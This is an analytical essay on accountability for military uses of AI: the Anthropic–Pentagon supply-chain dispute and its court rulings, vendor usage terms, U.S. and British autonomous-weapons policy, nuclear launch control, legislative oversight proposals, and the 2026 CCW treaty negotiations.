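Anthropic chose to sell its model Claude with conditions on its use. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out this history as undisputed.

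In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each limit (Amodei, 2026). He argued that today's models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, although such weapons may one day be critical to national defence. He had offered to help make the models more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance on moral grounds, even where the law allows it. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

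In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI. At a meeting on February 24 he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree, and threatened otherwise to either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

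| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocks the measures while the case continues |
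| April | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation under a second law |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the parallel designation by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The two courts applied different laws. Lin's case concerned a law aimed at an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system or maliciously add an unwanted function. She found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The company can't change or shut down a model after delivering it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close here"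 to a contract. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, in violation of the company's right to free speech.

The appeals court applied a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority held this law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions for ever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms.

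The majority said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated for speech, while the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

In early December 2026, Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law still appeared to be in force. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was likely to appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in its petition for a rehearing, argued that the appeals ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive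 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should set the limits

Neither court decided whether a supplier should limit what an army does with its product. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, who gave the government's view that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive as they can a president. Also, if eight suppliers each ban different uses, officers must know which model runs inside each tool before they can rely on it.

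Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and said its limits concerned only broad areas of use. The argument for letting a supplier set such limits is that it often knows best how its product fails. If the supplier in the truck case had refused to license its program for use on farmland until someone had tested it there, five people might have lived. Such a contract term is a warning that the customer can't overlook. The supplier still decides only what it sells, because an army that dislikes the term can buy from someone else.

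This argument supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Anthropic has special knowledge of Claude's reliability, but not of how much privacy Americans should give up for security, which is a question for Congress. Still, a company need not help with something it thinks is wrong while Congress decides.

The Pentagon's fear of a veto had some basis too. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer. A fixed limit that both sides accept beforehand avoids this problem because the military can plan around it.

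Anthropic's terms made the Pentagon answerable only for breach of contract, and the company could hardly have discovered a breach because it could not see the military's prompts. When one of its executives asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January, Michael cited the question as a reason to distrust the company, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Few suppliers will ask how an army used their product if they can lose contracts for asking.

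### OpenAI's and Google's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day the government cut off Anthropic. OpenAI claims much the same limits on weapons and surveillance as Anthropic, but its contract words them differently. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promise about weapons. In April 2026, *The Information* reported that Google had signed an agreement for classified work covering any lawful government purpose.

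| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Banned | Model may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight |
| Domestic surveillance | Mass surveillance banned | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through bought data | Mass surveillance not intended without appropriate human oversight |
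| Company's means of enforcement | The contract, with no view of how the military uses the model | Its own filters, cleared staff and the right to end the contract | No right to veto lawful operations |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the clause on weapons, which applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Pentagon policy permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so the clause alone adds little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so relaxing those policies later would not loosen the contract's limits. It also says the model runs only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need it on board. But a model in the cloud can recommend targets to an operator at a desk, as the truck program did.

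Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued soon after the deal that the protections against surveillance looked misleading. On March 2 OpenAI published a further clause covering commercially acquired data. The company also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The Intercept (2026) objected that outsiders still had no proof that the limits would hold.

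OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's was, but OpenAI can check compliance better because it runs the filters itself. A company that finds a violation must decide whether to give up a valuable customer, and secrecy rules may prevent it from explaining its decision to the public.

### Directive 3000.09

The policy that OpenAI's contract refers to is Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. An official would apply it to a new system in five steps.

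1. **Classify the system.** The directive covers weapons but not cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles or software that isn't part of a weapon system. It divides weapons by what the operator does:

| Type | Who selects the target | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile | An operator | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon, such as Phalanx | The weapon, but an operator can stop it | Not if it defends crewed ships or bases, or deployed drones, against objects such as missiles |
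| Other autonomous weapon | The weapon | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment |

2. **Design it for human judgment.** Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require approval of each attack, a position the United States has also defended in Geneva.

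3. **Test it.** The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. Engineers must test it again after making changes.

4. **Get senior approval.** Where review is required, three officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research at the first review and for acquisition at the second. They check the design, the tests, the training and the legal advice. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, but not the legal check.

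5. **Use it with care.** Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the laws of war.

The directive uses the vague word "appropriate" because a crew with 20 seconds to stop a missile can't deliberate like a planner choosing which building to bomb. But this vagueness also makes a violation hard to prove. The truck operator's ten-second limit might be appropriate against mobile launchers, or it might be completely inappropriate, and the directive gives no way to tell.

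If officials treated the truck program as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, it would skip senior review but still need realistic tests, and a desert range is not a realistic test for farmland. If they called it an information system, the directive would not apply. Senior review, the strictest procedure, is reserved for weapons that are still rare, and the exemptions cover many of the systems with the worst known records. Patriot batteries defending a base would probably not need senior review, and software like Lavender might not count as part of a weapon.

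The directive makes named offices answerable for approving a weapon, and commanders and operators answerable for using it. The checks are mostly internal, and victims can't sue to enforce the directive. Congress has added some outside scrutiny by requiring the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

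### The June 2026 order

By contrast, President Trump's June memorandum orders faster adoption of AI and an update of Directive 3000.09. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed updating because people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. No new version of the directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force.

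The order and the directive don't have to conflict, since the Pentagon could speed up adoption by paying for more testers and test ranges. But an official who is held responsible only for meeting the deadline has a reason to shorten the tests. This is dangerous because inadequate testing, unlike a missed deadline, may go unnoticed until someone dies.

The president can hold officials to the order, and Congress can question them about it, though Congress's influence is limited. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command needs legislation, but according to the memo that Vincent obtained, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if none passes.

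### Britain's policy

Britain's Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in 2022 and more detailed internal rules, JSP 936, in 2024. The 2022 policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The American directive does not rule out any category of weapon, but the two differ less than they seem to, because "context-appropriate" is as flexible as the directive's "appropriate".

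The more useful difference is that the British rules cover AI throughout defence, including decision-support systems, so officials could not exempt the truck program by calling it an information system. Each defence organisation must also appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, so an inquiry could start with that officer.

Outside oversight is weak in Britain too. Parliamentary committees can question ministers, but ministers decide how much to reveal. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined.

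### Who may launch nuclear weapons

Governments have made clearer promises about nuclear weapons. In a 2022 policy, Britain promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But they set up no inspections, and neither country can examine the other's command software.

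American law is weaker than these statements suggest. In 2023 several members of Congress proposed a ban on spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress. In December 2024 Congress instead declared a national policy, with no penalty for violating it, that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

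Only the president can order a launch, so the president is clearly answerable for it. But nobody has to approve the order, and few people could hold a president to account after a nuclear war. A rule about the launch decision also does not cover who or what prepares the warning. A president with ten minutes to judge an AI system's report of incoming missiles is in much the same position as the truck's operator. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review addressed this by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

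### Telling legislatures about autonomous operations

Malik and colleagues propose a way for legislatures to learn what their own armed forces have authorised. Their proposal covers offensive cyber systems that can start operations without human approval of each one and might damage civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours of authorising such a system, the government would have to tell an oversight committee with access to secrets:

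- that it has identified who deployed and who commanded the system;
- that it has assessed whether the expected harm is proportionate;
- what the targets are and what side effects it foresees.

The committee could then hold a closed session to question the staff who carried out the review, and publish a redacted summary. Malik and colleagues reason that it is much harder to give consistent false answers to follow-up questions than to give a false written assurance. They know of no direct test of this idea.

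American law already requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 48 hours of certain operations to kill or capture particular people, but the Pentagon reports offensive cyber operations in quarterly briefings. If a cyber operation takes place on the first day of a quarter, Congress may not hear of it until more than three months later, as one item among many. Malik and colleagues propose amending the law on quarterly briefings to require a separate notice for each deployment.

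Most countries would have to change more than that. Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for operations under intelligence law, not military law. The laws that let committees see secrets often bar them from examining particular operations. Australia's law excludes past, current and proposed operations. In Britain the prime minister must agree that an operation is no longer under way before the committee may examine it, which gives the head of the government a say in whether the government is scrutinised.

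Canada's law offers a better model. A minister can block a review of a current operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify the committee at the start, so that a record exists outside the government even if the review comes later.

The proposal makes ministers and commanders answerable to people who don't work for them, which neither Directive 3000.09 nor a supplier's contract does. It would seldom stop an attack, because a cyber operation can finish well within 72 hours. A government might also avoid the duty by never formally deciding that a system meets the conditions. Malik and colleagues accept this objection and want the duty to start at authorisation.

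The proposal would not cover the truck program, which was not a cyber weapon and needed an operator's approval for each strike. A legislature could extend the proposal to targeting software and require a new notice whenever an army authorises a program for a different kind of terrain or target. A committee that received such a notice could have asked why the army had tested the truck program only in a desert.

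## The negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty

A government can relax the rules it writes for its own forces, and other countries have no legal right to object. A treaty would give them that right. States have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate binding rules.

### The convention and its rule of consensus

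The CCW, which dates from 1980, is a framework convention. Most of its rules are in five protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. States adopted the latest protocol in 2003. The convention has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a proposal by objecting.

Each protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a state that blocks one mainly stops others from using the CCW to write rules for themselves. It may still have good reason to block it, because a widely accepted protocol could make its weapons look illegitimate, put off its allies and customers, and eventually influence customary international law, which binds all states.

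After the first informal meetings, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, and it also works by consensus. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises its history.

### What the 2019 principles oblige anyone to do

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another calls for accountability under existing law, with each weapon operating within a responsible chain of human command.

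These principles are not legally binding, and their key phrases, "must be retained" and "must be ensured", don't specify who must do either. No state promised to name a responsible officer, keep records or investigate a death. In the truck case, the army could satisfy both principles by pointing to the operator, who is human and belongs to a chain of command. Requiring a human to answer without specifying which one may even encourage an army to choose whoever was closest to the incident.

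The principles rule out the excuse Wiener feared most, that the machine decided. A state that endorsed them could hardly tell a court that nobody answers for what its program did. But if Matthias is right that some errors are nobody's fault, states can't make someone blameworthy for them by agreeing that humans remain responsible. States can decide in advance who must explain an error and who must pay for it, but the principles leave that to existing law.

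### The draft rules

From 2024 the experts worked on a "rolling text", which their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. They spent 30 days of formal meetings on it over three years. Their task was to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. Supporters of new law mostly favour a two-part approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

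The text first has to define the weapons it covers. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines them as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A UN transcript records how in den Bosch explained the final definition on September 4, 2026, the experts' last day. It depends on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for. It also depends on who picks the targets. If officers send a weapon after a particular formation of launchers they have identified, they have chosen the targets. The definition applies if they instead tell the weapon to attack any launcher it finds in a valley, because the weapon then selects the targets.

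On this reading, an army could not avoid the rules by assigning an operator to a weapon that can also fire by itself. But the rules would not cover the truck program if the missile could not launch without approval, nor would they cover most decision-support software.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, described the draft of July 2026 in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It contained these rules:

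- Nobody may use an autonomous weapon if they can't anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the laws of war require.
- People must exercise judgment and control over the weapon, and the draft listed four sets of practical measures for doing so.
- States must test the weapon, including in realistic and varied conditions.
- The way it identifies, selects and attacks targets must be adequately predictable and reliable, and people must be able to trace and explain how it works.

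The experts had already agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A calculation shows why limits of time and area matter. Suppose that in farm country one civilian vehicle that looks like a launcher appears per hour in every 100 square kilometres. A weapon that searches 400 square kilometres for 24 hours can expect to meet

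0.01 × 400 × 24 = 96

such vehicles. If it searches 4 square kilometres for half an hour, the expected number is 0.02. A commander can also watch the smaller area on video before releasing the weapon, and so has a much better chance of foreseeing what it will hit.

The draft of March 2026 repeated that responsibility cannot pass to machines and referred to a "chain of human command and control", according to *Box V* (2026), a statement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The draft also listed steps to help users understand how a system works, which the coalition welcomed. Those steps would do more for accountability than the general principle because they address the knowledge condition. A commander who withheld such information from an operator would also be answerable for that specific act.

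The ICRC wanted two more rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it is hard for a machine to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The second would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because the status of other objects can change. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon finds it. The December 2025 draft included the second rule, but it had been removed by July.

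### The changes of September 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on September 4, after further cuts. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relays *The Washington Post*'s account of the last day, which drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks. In a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and campaigners out of the room, American and Russian diplomats pushed through heavy changes to the text. The two delegations had about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations could not keep up. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, reports that the rewriting took place in the final 15 hours.

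| Subject | What the cuts removed | What remained, by the chair's account |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Human review, before a strike, of targets that AI had identified | A requirement of human judgment and control, with some detail on how people exercise it |
| Performance | The requirement that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way | A requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects |
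| Ethics | The duty to consider ethics when using such weapons | Existing law |

There are arguments for some of these cuts. If the clause on human review covered every target, it would have effectively banned autonomous weapons, including guns that defend ships against missiles. The word "reliable" means little without a number, but removing it also removes a standard for judging a commander. Sending out an autonomous version of the truck program after trials only in a desert would probably have broken a specific rule in the July wording. Under the September wording, a critic would have to argue that nobody could have understood the program's effects among farms, which is harder to prove.

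谭 also notes that the Pentagon's directive contains provisions similar to several of those cut. The United States was therefore resisting internationally some of what it requires of its own forces. These positions are consistent, since the Pentagon can rewrite its directive at any time.

The following week, in den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the agreed elements were "a monumental result", according to the transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained of important deletions and last-minute changes by a few delegations. Austria still wanted to use the text as the basis for negotiations, as did Human Rights Watch in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

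### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference that would decide what to do with the text opened on November 16. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol by the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in 2027 and another 15 in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

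A clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. *Jurist*, a legal news service, cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one (Jurist also gives the American position, which was to prefer voluntary norms). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The fullest account of what followed is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the successive wordings speak for themselves:

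| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
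| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The last change removed that word and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument, and only then will states decide whether it will be binding.

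The verb in the mandate probably matters less than the attention it has received suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which led to a binding treaty. But that mandate specified a convention, while the autonomous weapons mandate specifies only an instrument, which could also be a political declaration or a compilation of existing law. The experts had considered both of these options before, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. Because the parties must agree on the result by consensus, any of them can block a binding text in 2028, as Russia did in 2026.

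Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the outcome a significant achievement but admits that the glass may be half empty. Half empty seems about right, because the majority gave up almost everything that would have made the draft hard to ignore, although the mandate does commit states to draft something, which earlier ones did not.

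### Whether existing law is enough

In September, Russia's delegate argued against new law, saying that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI and that Russia sees no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. The delegate also said that such weapons may reduce harm to civilians, and that human control is important but each state should decide what form it takes.

Almost everyone accepts that the laws of war bind the people who plan and carry out an attack, whatever weapon they use. But these general duties can leave particular questions open, so states have often added specific rules. They banned blinding laser weapons in a 1995 CCW protocol, before any army had made wide use of them. Russia and the United States both accepted that protocol, so neither can object to preventive bans in principle. They can still argue that a blinding laser is a single kind of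 weapon with a single cruel effect, while autonomy is a feature of many weapons, some of which protect people.

Turkey's statement on the experts' last day shows a weakness in the case for relying on existing law. Turkey joined the consensus on condition that the elements created no new obligations. It also pointed out that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains rules on verifying targets and reviewing weapons. The United States has not joined it either. Unwritten law binds both countries, but states dispute what it requires. Existing law therefore binds different states to different rules, and a treaty could reduce these differences among its members.

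Austria made a related argument in September, warning of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". If each state chooses its own form of human control, one may require ten minutes of review and another six seconds, and both can claim to comply. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes a dispute among the experts themselves, a year earlier, over what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means.

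The campaign group Stop Killer Robots goes further in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), arguing that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That seems too strong, since a commander who releases an uncontrollable weapon is accountable for releasing it. A better argument is that requiring control makes violations easier to prove. If a treaty required a commander to set an area and a time limit, and the commander set neither, an inquiry could establish the breach from the orders alone, without working out what anyone foresaw.

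New rules would also have a drawback, since a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would prohibit even a machine that spared the wounded better than soldiers do, if one could be built. The ICRC doubts that such weapons would be safe in any realistic combat situation, and adds that armed groups and police forces might get hold of them. The ICRC's position is stronger on present evidence, because Arkin's hope that machines could behave better than soldiers is still largely untested in war.

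### Routes outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states that want rules must now look outside the CCW. States have done so before, on landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate separately, and they agreed on a ban in 1997. After the CCW failed to agree on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, Norway started a similar process in 2007, and more than 100 states adopted a ban the following year. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

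This approach is quick because reluctant states stay away. But inspectors can find and count mines and cluster bombs, while autonomy may be a software setting. Two drones with the same hardware could differ only in whether the program waits for approval, and a state could change that with an update the night before an attack. Members would need to rely more on test records, logs and orders than on counting weapons.

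States could also negotiate a treaty through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2012 and 2013 a few states blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly can open negotiations by majority vote, but it can't force a state to join a treaty.

The votes on autonomous weapons suggest that most states would support a treaty, though probably fewer than voted for the resolutions. In December 2024, the General Assembly passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. On October 29, 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee voted to urge the CCW to advance to negotiations. The same three states, the United States and Israel voted no, and nine states abstained. That resolution asked for negotiations on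 "an instrument", which need not be binding, so the 98 states in the campaigners' count are a better guide to how many might support a treaty. Fewer still might join one that the main military powers rejected.

Governments have also signed non-binding declarations. In 2023 the United States launched one on military AI and autonomy, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and under it, states should train the people who use AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias. That provision would have addressed the truck operator's problem more directly than the Geneva text. There is also a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the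 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. The loss of American support shows how easily a country can abandon a declaration. A country can also withdraw from a treaty, as Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to do with the landmine ban in 2025, but it has to give notice and explain itself.

### A treaty without the main military powers

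A treaty modelled on the landmine ban would change who is held responsible inside its member states. That ban obliges each member to punish people under its jurisdiction who violate it. A similar rule for autonomous weapons could make it a crime to field one without realistic tests, or to release one without limits on time and area. A prosecutor could charge a commander for omitting these precautions, without proving that a subordinate had committed a war crime. Company directors in member states could face charges for building a prohibited weapon, even if they built it for a foreign army.

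A treaty without the United States and Russia would do much less to restrain the armies most likely to use these weapons. The two countries would have no duties to its members, and their soldiers would answer to the same courts as before. The treaty might put some indirect pressure on them. The United States never joined the ban on cluster munitions, but Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016 and said that the political climate had made export approvals hard to get. But the United States still sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023.

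Suppose a strict treaty's members carry out a tenth of the world's autonomous attacks, and the treaty ensures that someone answers for half of the wrongful deaths these cause. If wrongful deaths are spread evenly across attacks, the treaty covers 5% of them worldwide. A weaker agreement that included the main powers would do better if it covered even 6%. So the campaigners' choice to go outside the CCW makes sense only if the instrument due in 2028 will achieve very little, or if a strict treaty would influence states that stay out of it. The first looks likely after what happened to the text in September and November. The second is much less certain, because armies that depended on autonomous weapons would find them harder to give up than landmines.

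Neither kind of agreement would help the families in the truck case if it covered only weapons that attack without human approval. The families would gain more from a rule requiring states to investigate every civilian death and publish the findings, whether or not a person had approved the attack. The mandate for 2027 and 2028 concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so that rule would probably have to come from a different negotiation.
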